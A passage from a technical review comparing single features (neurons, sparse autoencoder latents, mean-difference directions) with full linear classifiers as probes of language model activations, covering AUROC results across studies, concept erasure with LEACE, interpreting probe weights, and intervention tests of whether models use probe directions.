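On clinical notes, the mean-difference probe was better in all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUROC on held-out questions. On textbook prose, the logistic probe was better in three of the four models, with an average AUROC of 0.776 against 0.754. Both gaps were larger when Mishra and colleagues trained the probes on activations at the first token of the answer. The logistic probe was then better by 0.072 on textbook prose and worse by 0.118 on clinical notes.

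The textbook advantage is less certain than the clinical-note one. The test set had only 100 questions, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.06 on either side of each logistic AUROC. The researchers also picked the layer where the logistic probe did best on that same test set, which favours that probe. Still, the first-answer-token result also shows an advantage, so the logistic probe probably did gain something from the correlations in textbook prose, even with only 400 examples per class and several thousand features.

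Averaging over all the styles hides these differences. In a breakdown that includes rewrites of the training questions, the logistic probe scored higher in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and style, yet the average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.721 for the logistic probe and 0.724 for the mean difference. The logistic probe did better than the mean difference on the style it was trained on and worse on the most unfamiliar one.

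It seems likely that the L2 penalty was too weak, and that the probe's loss on clinical notes came from cancelling interference, or fitting chance patterns, in ways that worked only for textbook prose. Mishra and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty caused the loss by making the probe rely too heavily on the textbook data. This is unlikely, because increasing the penalty moves a probe towards the mean-difference direction, which did better on those notes. Refitting the probe with stronger penalties and testing it again on the clinical notes would help to decide between these explanations.

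## Comparisons of one feature with many in language models

One of the earliest close matches came from a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the network's 4,096 units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A threshold on a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. Under the normal model, those accuracies correspond to separations of 2.85 and 2.93.

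In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied this question in seven transformer language models, using k-sparse probes for more than 100 properties of text. In middle layers they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a passage is in French. In early layers, properties were more often spread over combinations of neurons.

Later comparisons mostly use SAE latents. Each latent is supposed to respond to one recognisable thing, so it should be easier to find a latent that matches a full classifier than a neuron that does.

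### A plateau that ends after ten latents

In their audit of GPT-2 small, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the same procedure for one latent, for all 24,576 and for several numbers in between, so the audit shows how the results change with the number of latents. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated 300 prompts from templates, varying the names, the place and the object given, and the model got 239 right.

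To predict the 61 failures, they averaged each latent over the last three tokens of the prompt and ranked the latents by how far each one separated failures from successes. They then fitted a logistic regression to the top $k$ latents, training on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest, and repeated this five times. They name the solver but don't give a penalty strength, so they probably used scikit-learn's default L2 penalty.

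| Features | AUROC | Implied AUROC on prompts without "the keys" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top latent | 0.839 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 | 0.838 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 | 0.837 | 0.50 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 | 0.61 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 | 0.77 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 | 0.79 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 | 0.81 |
| Raw activation (768 numbers) | 0.929 | 0.80 |

The last column is calculated from their counts, and it depends on an oddity in the data. The object is "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those but on only 19 of the other 255. The top latent, labelled "cryptographic keys", barely activates unless the prompt mentions keys, so it predicts failure by detecting that word.

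Suppose a classifier ranks every keys prompt above every other prompt, and cannot tell the 42 failures among them from the 3 successes. Draw a random failure and a random success. The failure is a keys prompt with probability 42/61, and it then wins against any success without keys and ties with one that has them. If the failure is not a keys prompt, it can only win against a success that isn't one either, and it does so with some probability $a$. Adding up the cases gives

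$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.684 + 0.308\,a,$$

where $a$ is the classifier's AUROC on the 255 prompts without keys. A pure keys detector has $a = 0.5$ and an overall AUROC of 0.838. The first ten latents together reach 0.837, so they appear to be ten keys detectors, and the nine that follow the first are redundant.

Two other results from the audit support this reading. The top ten latents all had separations above 2.6, but when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the keys prompts, the largest separation of any latent fell to 1.40. They also generated the prompts again with four other random seeds. The keys prompts still failed at least 75% of the time, but in each new run the top latent was different from the original one and had already been in the original top ten. Latents that are near-copies of each other should change rank in this way when the sample changes.

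Complementary latents come late in the ranking because few failures depend on them. If a latent separates the failures without keys from the successes by 1.4 standard deviations but responds to keys prompts as it does to ordinary successes, only 19 of the 61 failures raise its average. Its separation over all the prompts is then about $1.4 \times 19/61$, or 0.44, and more than 200 latents have a larger separation. The AUROC rises well before that rank, which suggests that some latents between the 11th and the 50th respond both to keys and to whatever goes wrong in the other prompts.

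The curve is flat up to $k = 10$, and the first ten latents detect only the failures that the word "keys" accounts for. On the rest, they do no better than chance, while the full set has an implied AUROC of about 0.81. With only 19 failures, the standard error of that figure is about 0.06, so its exact value is uncertain, but it is clearly above chance. A researcher who stopped at $k = 10$ would have wrongly concluded that one latent held all the information about failure in the model's activations.

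Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts, including those they later tested on, which would inflate the results for 20, 50 and 100 latents. Classifiers that use the raw activation or the full set of latents require no ranking and score just as high, so the improvement doesn't depend on this overlap.

The classifier did surprisingly well for one with 24,576 weights and only 240 training prompts. If the latents had carried independent noise, estimation error would have ruined its accuracy. But most latents are zero on any given prompt, and the prompts vary only in which of 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence templates they use, so the effective number of noisy features is probably far smaller than the number of weights.

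### Curves over many tasks

A single small data set with one dominant word could be unusual. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the comparison on 113 two-class data sets, with subjects ranging from grammar and spam to the nationality of historical figures. They used activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each prompt and trained on up to 1,024 examples. For the sparse probes, they kept the $k$ latents with the largest difference between class means and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. They compared these mainly with an L2-penalised logistic regression on the raw activation. They used validation data to choose both penalties from a range spanning a factor of ten billion, so a poorly chosen penalty is unlikely to have weakened the classifier on the raw activation.

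On almost every data set, the test AUROC rose as $k$ went from 1 to 512. Most curves climbed smoothly, but a few jumped at a particular $k$, as one would expect if a complementary latent ranked low. Even so, probes on latents at the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the data sets.

How closely the best single latent matches logistic regression on the raw activation depends on the task. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best of 128 candidate latents for each data set, which slightly favours the single latent. For detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the single latent scored 0.999 and logistic regression scored 1.000. The scores were 0.907 and 0.999 for detecting spam messages, and 0.812 and 0.987 for headlines from Donald Trump's presidency.

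Some of the near-perfect latents relied on a shortcut. One latent scored about 0.99 on each of three data sets for detecting whether a news story belongs to a particular topic, with a different topic in each. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the prompts, and the same latent scored 1.000 on a task of detecting whether a text is short. When one latent matches a classifier built on many features on such a data set, one property of the text nearly determines the label, and that property may be unrelated to the task's name.

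Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 latents in eight models, on two sentiment tasks, a news-topic task and an emotion task. They ranked latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reduces uncertainty about the label. They repeated the ranking inside each training fold and tuned the penalty by cross-validation. The table gives average accuracy (%) for four of the models.

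| Model | Best latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Raw activation | 20 random latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 47.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 47.1 |

One latent is far behind in every model, but the averages exaggerate its weakness on two-class problems. The news task has four classes and the emotion task has six. A single number can hardly sort texts into six groups, however informative it is. If the classes were equally common, guessing would average about 35% over the four tasks. So the averages can't show whether one latent would match a full classifier on sentiment alone.

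The comparison between 100 latents and the raw activation is fairer, since both give the probe many dimensions. A gap remains in all eight models, from 1.0 point in GPT-2 to 4.2 points in Qwen-2.5-7B. It could come from latents ranked below the hundredth or from information the SAE loses, and telling which would require a probe on all the latents.

How a researcher summarises the tokens also changes the curve. In the results above, Delisle and Tan averaged the latents over up to 64 tokens. When they used only the final token, accuracy with 20 latents dropped from 75.1% to 63.5% in GPT-2 and from 79.8% to 69.1% in Gemma-2-9B. The number of latents a concept seems to need therefore depends partly on how the features were computed.

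The curves level off earliest in a study with very simple text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained k-sparse probes on several kinds of SAE for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. With most kinds, a probe on about ten latents performed nearly as well as a probe on the whole activation. In Gemma-2-2B, probes on the original coordinates needed more features to reach the same level. Probes on latents from SAEs with a plain L1 penalty, the oldest design, were still improving between 10 and 50 latents.

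Mueller and colleagues plotted the full classifier beside their curve, which had nearly reached it when it leveled off at ten latents. The curve in the GPT-2 audit also leveled off at ten latents, but well below the full classifier. One latent was not enough in either study. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over several latents.

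Their measure is the correlation between a probe's score and the label, which exposes differences that AUROC hides. With classes of equal size and the same spread, the correlation is

$$\frac{d'}{\sqrt{d'^2+4}}.$$

As the separation increases from 2 to 4, the correlation increases from 0.71 to 0.89, so some ties that researchers report at an AUROC of 0.99 might appear as gaps when measured by correlation.

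The choice of features matters most when $k$ is small. In Pythia-70M, Mueller and colleagues compared two selection rules that Gurnee and colleagues had used. One ranks features by the difference between their class means, and the other fits an L1-penalised probe to all the features and keeps the ones with the largest weights. The L1 rule did better at small $k$, but the mean-difference rule overtook it between five and ten features. Redundancy would explain the L1 rule's advantage at small $k$, since an L1 penalty tends to skip near-copies that a ranking by class means can include. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's curve might have started rising sooner if they had used the L1 rule.

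### Weak baselines and wrong labels

In all of these comparisons, the full classifier either beat the single feature or tied with it, and ties occurred only near the top of the scale. Cases where the single feature wins are worth examining because a full classifier can lose for reasons unrelated to the features.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting text about biological weapons in a synthetic data set. For both kinds of probe, they took the largest value of each latent or activation coordinate over all the tokens of a prompt.

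Kantamneni and colleagues argue that taking the maximum over tokens for both latents and raw activations handicaps the raw activations. A latent that responds to weapons is high on the relevant token and zero elsewhere, so its maximum picks out that token. A raw coordinate mixes many concepts, so its maximum may come from any token and reflect any of those concepts. The researchers tried a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to as well as which direction to read.

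Taking each latent's maximum over tokens, instead of its last-token value, raised the share of data sets on which latents beat the last-token baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled probes for both sides. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore come from a weak full classifier. The researchers could not test Anthropic's own data set, so Anthropic's result may still be an exception.

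The Anthropic researchers also found that a classifier using the part of the activation that their SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as one using the latents. Each part was therefore nearly sufficient on its own, which is compatible with redundancy but doesn't establish it. Checking whether a classifier does better with both parts would help to determine whether they are redundant. The finding does mean that a classifier given every latent has not been given everything in the activation.

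Kantamneni and colleagues expected small samples to favour sparse probes and tested this with training sets from 2 to 1,024 examples. For each data set and size, they used validation data to choose among five baseline methods, then repeated the selection with SAE probes using 16 or 128 latents added to the list. Adding the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance on average at any size.

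This suggests that estimation error in probes on raw activations is smaller than one would expect from the number of coordinates. Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam and honesty probes, which worked with very few positive examples, are evidence for the same conclusion. The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for a single well-chosen latent, though. The list contained no one-latent probes, and when several methods scored perfectly on the validation data, as happened with a handful of examples, the researchers' tie-breaking rule picked an SAE probe.

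Sparse probes were also no more robust to unfamiliar text. On eight data sets with altered test prompts, logistic regression on raw activations usually did better than the SAE probe. The "living room" latent scored 0.99 or more in English but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase. In the previous section, mean-difference directions often generalized better than fitted probes to new kinds of text. A single latent is even simpler than those directions, but its simplicity came from covering only a narrow part of the concept.

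Cutting the number of latents did help in two cases. On three of the altered data sets, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. On the third task, about whether a historical figure was a politician, eight latents did better than one.

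Kantamneni and colleagues did find a tie between a single latent and larger classifiers on one data set, apparently because many of its labels were wrong. The data set, CoLA, is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text reached an AUROC of only 0.76, but it was active on many plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. When three large language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

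They then scored each classifier against the majority vote instead of the original labels. The single latent was about as accurate as both a probe on 128 latents and logistic regression on the raw activation. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst.

In the second result, agreeing with the original label of a mislabelled sentence counts as an error, so a classifier that has learned the labels well is bound to score badly. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The overall tie is still informative. If some of the labelling mistakes follow a pattern, a classifier with thousands of weights can learn that pattern along with the concept, and more training data with the same mistakes would not correct it. Bad labels can therefore remove a classifier's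 advantage even when it has plenty of data and a well-chosen penalty.

### One latent and one direction

A benchmark with artificial activations shows why a single latent can perform worse than the full classifier even when the concept does not take many directions to represent.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations of 768 numbers by adding vectors from a list of 16,384. Each vector stands for one artificial concept, which is present or absent in each sample. The concepts co-occur in realistic ways, and some can appear only when a broader concept is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Each concept has exactly one direction by construction, although the directions overlap slightly because there are far more of them than dimensions.

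They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and matched each latent to the concept whose vector it most resembled. They scored each latent as a detector by its F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of detections that are correct) and $R$ is recall (the share of true cases detected). The best kind of SAE averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations, fitted separately for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts, averaged 0.974.

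A single latent can be clearly worse than a full classifier even when the concept is one direction. The logistic probe also uses a single direction, but it uses labels to find a good one. An SAE is trained without labels, and when it has fewer latents than concepts, it saves space by using one latent for several concepts that tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that strengthening the correlations between concepts slightly lowered F1, as this explanation predicts.

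Part of the gap may come from the threshold. A latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero, while logistic regression fits its threshold to the data. SAEs with more active latents per sample had higher recall but lower precision, so a fitted threshold might balance the two better than zero does. The comparison also covers somewhat different sets of concepts, since the latents' best matches need not be the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

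A high F1 is much harder to achieve than a high AUROC when a concept is rare. The logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.9999, but about 2% of their alarms were false and they missed about 3% of true cases. For a concept present in one sample in a thousand, a detector that catches 97% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others has a precision of only 49%. Two detectors of a rare behaviour could have the same AUROC but raise very different numbers of false alarms.

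Choosing a direction without labels can fail far more badly. In several of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that component accounts for 99.9% of the variance between tokens, yet a probe on it alone averaged 38.7% accuracy over the four tasks, barely above guessing. Removing it barely changed the full classifier's accuracy, from 86.2% to 86.3%, so almost all the information needed for classification was in the remaining 0.1% of the variance.

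The first component alone scored between 38% and 40% in all eight models. In arguing for compressing activations before fitting a probe, Njaradi and colleagues assume that the labels follow the dominant direction to some degree, but here they hardly follow it at all. A single direction is competitive only if it is connected to the concept, either through labels, as with the mean difference, or through an SAE that happens to have a latent for that concept.

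### Where a match appears

The table compares the single-feature results with those of the largest classifier each study fitted. The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Measure | One feature | Full classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, "living room" | AUROC | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, spam | AUROC | 0.907 | 0.999 |
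| Kantamneni and colleagues, Trump-era headlines | AUROC | 0.812 | 0.987 |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi, task failure | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.933 |
| Delisle and Tan, four tasks, eight models | Accuracy | 56–63% | 79–86% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, artificial concepts | F1 | about 0.88 | 0.974 |

A single latent matches the full classifier when the label nearly coincides with something that one latent detects, such as a fixed phrase or the length of a text. It falls behind when the positive examples have several causes, as the failures of GPT-2 small do, or when the label depends on broad knowledge, as the date of a headline does. Smith and colleagues' comparison suggests that it also falls behind on harmful intent. The sentiment neuron is the best example of a near-match on a task that isn't trivial, and its network was trained only on reviews, where sentiment matters to almost every sentence.

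A gap between the full classifier and a single feature is easier to interpret than a tie. Weight spreading, estimation error and poor pooling all make the full classifier worse, so they can hide a gap but cannot create one on fresh test data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's full classifier beat the top latent by 0.09 even though it was probably untuned, so the remaining features must add information. Their ten-latent plateau can be attributed to redundancy because classifiers fitted in the same way to more features did improve.

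A tie between one feature and a full classifier is informative only if the full classifier is strong. Kantamneni and colleagues used a strong one, with tuned penalties and several rival methods, but their clearest tie is at an AUROC of 0.999, too close to the maximum to show whether the two separate the classes equally well. Scores in Anthropic's comparison were low enough for a difference to show, but its way of pooling tokens probably weakened the raw-activation classifier. Among the two-class tasks covered here, only CoLA provides an SAE result with both a tuned full classifier and a tie well below the maximum, and faulty labels complicate that result.

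## What a matching direction does not show

If a single direction matches a strong, well-tuned classifier, it separates these two classes, in this kind of data, about as well as the classifier does. The match alone does not show that the information is nowhere else in the activation, that the features with large weights carry the signal, that the model itself uses the direction, or that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

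### Whether the information lies only there

An obvious test is to remove the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, then train a new probe on what remains. After the removal, all activations get the same score on that direction. If the new probe fails, the direction seems to have contained all the information a probe could use.

But the result depends on which direction the researcher removes. In the suppressor example ($d_1 = 2$, $d_2 = 0$, $\rho = 0.9$), the best probe uses $x_1 - 0.9x_2$. With two features, removing that direction leaves only the perpendicular one, $0.9x_1 + x_2$. Its gap is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and its variance is $0.81 + 1 + 1.62 = 3.43$, so the label is still readable from it, with a separation of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.75.

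The mean-difference direction in this example is feature 1 alone, which classifies much worse than the best probe. Yet removing it does more damage than removing the best probe's direction, because it leaves feature 2, which doesn't separate the classes at all.

Removing a direction deletes the part of the gap between the class means that lies along it. Removing the direction of the mean difference therefore deletes the whole gap, but removing a fitted direction that is not parallel to it leaves some of the gap, which a new probe can use.

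Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant score exactly when the class means are equal. Their theorem covers any convex loss, including the logistic loss and squared error. For such a loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. If the class means are equal, any linear probe gives both classes the same average score, so giving every example that score would have an expected loss no higher than the probe's. If the means differ, some linear probe has a lower expected logistic loss than any constant score.

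The theorem is about expected loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both classes have a mean of 0, but treating lower scores as more harmful gives an AUROC of 0.9. The few large positive scores cancel the many small negative ones in the mean but hardly affect the ranking. Sparse features can produce such distributions.

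Before this theorem, researchers usually removed a concept over many rounds. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) trained a linear classifier, removed its direction, trained another on the remainder, and so on, because classifiers could often still recover the concept after one removal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 such rounds with a single removal of the mean difference, in experiments on gender in word representations. The single removal protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less. The number of rounds mostly reflects how poorly each fitted direction lines up with the mean difference, so it is not a good estimate of how many directions gender occupies.

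LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, uses both directions at once. Among all linear edits that equalise the class means, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. For two classes, their formula simplifies to

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot \mathbf{d}}\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathbf{d}$ is the mean difference and $w$ is the best probe direction. LEACE computes a score along $w$ but subtracts along $\mathbf{d}$. In the suppressor example, it replaces $x_1$ by $0.9x_2$ (plus a constant), which keeps the part of feature 1 that feature 2 predicts. With equal class sizes, the average squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for simply removing feature 1.

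People disagreed in the comments on a blog post about what a successful removal implies about redundancy. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) examined Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a probe that separates true from false answers without using labels. Roger ran the method 20 times, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the first probe's direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. But when Roger removed the mean-difference direction instead, accuracy dropped to about 50% for both Contrast-Consistent Search and supervised probes.

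Roger concluded that one direction contained all the linearly available information, and that the 20 good probes therefore did not result from "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. One commenter objected with the counterexample of a list of numbers, each equal to the same quantity plus a tiny independent error. The list is redundant because any single number reveals the quantity almost perfectly, yet subtracting the list's average from every number removes the quantity completely. Roger replied that the post had used "redundancy" to mean that removing any single direction would not be enough. Another commenter suspected that the result was a fact about linear algebra and not about language models.

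The theorem in *LEACE* largely supports the objectors. Removing the mean difference defeats linear probes on any data set with two classes, apart from exceptions like the AUROC example, so the drop to 50% is little evidence of how UnifiedQA stores truth. The drop also doesn't distinguish redundant features from complementary ones. Suppose there are 20 features, each with a separation of 2. Their combined separation is only 2.10 if their within-class correlation is 0.9, but 8.94 if they are independent. In both cases, 20 perpendicular directions classify equally well, and removing the mean difference leaves nothing for a linear probe to use.

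Combining the 20 probes would have distinguished between these two possibilities. A commenter suggested this, but Roger had not tried it and expected little improvement. Another commenter, who helped develop the original method, guessed that all 20 probes sorted the statements in roughly the same way. If so, the probes amount to one way of telling true from false, even though their directions are perpendicular.

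Removal is informative when the direction comes from a fitted probe, because if nothing is readable afterwards, that direction must be nearly parallel to the mean difference. But the information can still be present in many features. In the 20-feature example, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the mean-difference direction, yet each contains nearly all the information if the correlation is 0.9.

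A linear probe's failure also doesn't mean that other classifiers would fail. If harmful prompts are more spread out than harmless ones around the same mean, a prompt's distance from that mean can still help predict its label.

### Whether heavily weighted features carry the signal

In the suppressor example, feature 2 gets almost as much weight as feature 1, although it only cancels noise. Because its weight is negative, a researcher might describe it as a feature that fires on harmless requests.

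The same mistake can affect maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished the filter (the weights that extract a signal) from the pattern (what the signal produces in the measurements). A feature can have a large filter weight even if the signal doesn't affect it, or little weight even if the signal does.

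*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a small example. Suppose the strength of one brain connection equals a person's cognitive score minus a disturbance from motion, and the strength of a second connection equals that disturbance alone. Adding the two predicts the score perfectly, so both connections get a weight of 1, even though the second has nothing to do with cognition.

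To recover the pattern, multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features and divide by the variance of the probe's score:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}.$$

For the suppressor, the within-class covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the weights are 1 and −0.9. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ for feature 1 and $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ for feature 2. Dividing by the variance of the score, which is also 0.19, gives a pattern of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. This pattern agrees with the mean difference, as it always does for the best linear probe, because that probe's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d}$.

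The conversion is less reliable for a regularised probe. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights in this example are 1 and −0.45. Using the same within-class covariance, the converted pattern is proportional to 0.595 and 0.45, which makes feature 2 look almost as closely related to harmfulness as feature 1. This happens because the penalty keeps the probe from cancelling all the interference, and what remains appears in the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which uses this conversion, notes that regularisation and correlations can affect the signs, and interprets only the magnitudes. In this example, the magnitudes would also mislead. For a two-valued label, it is simpler to subtract one class mean from the other, without using the probe.

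It is also a mistake to ignore a feature because its weight is zero. A redundant feature with a separation of 1 has an ideal weight of zero, but used alone it still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.76. Similarly, when the weight for a strong signal is spread across many features, each individual weight can look small.

Weights do show exactly how much the probe's score will change if one feature changes and the others stay fixed, which someone trying to fool the probe would want to know. They are also a fair guide to the signal when correlations within each class are weak. At a correlation of 0.1, the suppressor's ideal weight is only a tenth of feature 1's. Haufe and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to the purpose. In their example, a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue has to know where a function originates, which good decoding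 alone can't establish.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe's training data contain activations and labels, but nothing about what the later layers do with those activations. A direction can therefore predict a quantity accurately without affecting the model's output. The usual test for an effect is to change the activation along the direction and see whether the output changes as expected.

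*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) did this for probes that predict a number. It compared an ordinary least-squares probe, which has no penalty, with ridge probes at a range of penalty strengths. The reference was distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until interventions along it change the output in the right way, regardless of how well the direction predicts the number.

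Emneby and colleagues' first test used a small four-layer transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network needs to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. The team fitted probes to these probabilities, using all possible sequences of one to eight symbols. The probabilities also determine the correct prediction for the next symbol, so the team could calculate exactly what the network should output after any intervention.

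The second test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Each prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. The probes predicted the year from the activation at the last token of the name. For the intervention, the researchers replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from someone born in a different decade, for example replacing a 1920s component with a 1980s one. If the model uses that direction to represent birth years, the predicted digit should then move from 2 towards 8.

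| Network | Direction | Error in predicting the target | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
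| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Errors are mean squared errors, and the ridge rows use the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention. The unpenalised probes predicted their targets best but had almost no influence on the output. In Llama-2-7B, the error without intervention was 13.7, and the ridge probe and the reference direction each roughly halved it.

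Emneby and colleagues explain the difference by looking at one principal component at a time. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and a component with standard deviation $\sigma$ is unrelated to it. In a sample of $n$ examples, their covariance will still be about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. Least squares divides this by the component's variance, which gives a weight of about

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

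Without a ridge penalty, an irrelevant component with $\sigma = 1$ typically gets a weight of 0.011 from 8,000 examples, and one with $\sigma = 0.01$ gets 1.1. Among irrelevant components, those that vary least therefore get the largest weights. Ridge regression adds $\lambda/n$ to the variance in each weight's denominator. At the penalty selected for Llama-2-7B, the first weight shrinks to about 0.005 and the second to about 0.0001.

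Chance covariance would explain the Llama result well, and an ordinary test set would have exposed the problem. When the researchers held out a fifth of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28.

In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted even held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet intervening along its directions had no effect. Good performance on new data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses a direction. The researchers don't establish where the covariance along these low-variance components comes from. A single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, and at that scale rounding error could contribute.

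A combination of components might affect the output even if none does so alone. To check, Emneby and colleagues reran the reference search on Llama-2-7B, restricting it to the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe. They found no direction that changed the predicted decade. The check was incomplete because these components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

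The interventions along Llama's unpenalised direction were also small. The standard deviation along it is about 13 times smaller than along the ridge direction, so swapping two people's values moves the activation much less. The experiment shows that the variation that normally occurs along the unpenalised direction hardly affects the output, but a larger push might still have an effect. Emneby and colleagues had a good reason to stay within the normal range, because unnatural values can activate pathways that the network never otherwise uses.

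The distinction between filters and patterns probably explains part of the result. Moving an activation along a probe's weights also changes the features that the probe uses only to cancel noise. In the suppressor example, moving along $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ lowers feature 2, which has no connection with harmfulness. Moving along the pattern would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the information. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is the covariance of each coordinate with the target. A ridge probe's direction approaches this pattern as its penalty grows.

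But interventions in both networks worked best at an intermediate penalty, so the pattern was not the best direction to push. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction moved away from the reference again when the penalty became too strong. The selected ridge direction was also not simply the direction of greatest variance. It contained little of Llama's first principal component, which had about 6,700 times as much variance.

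The ridge results are the best evidence for inferring use from prediction. Emneby and colleagues fitted each ridge probe only to predict the target, and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen penalties. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26° to the reference direction is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

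Even the best directions gave only partial control over the output, and the researchers tested only one language model, Llama-2-7B. Their theory shows why an unpenalised probe can go wrong, but not that a penalised one will find a direction the model uses. The theory also covers only regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. A two-class probe selected for accuracy, the usual kind in comparisons with a single feature, might behave differently.

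Mean-difference directions have some direct experimental support. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed them for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness. They added each vector to the activations of three models as they answered neutral prompts. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. At the best combination of layer and strength, the combined score averaged between 1.18 and 1.27.

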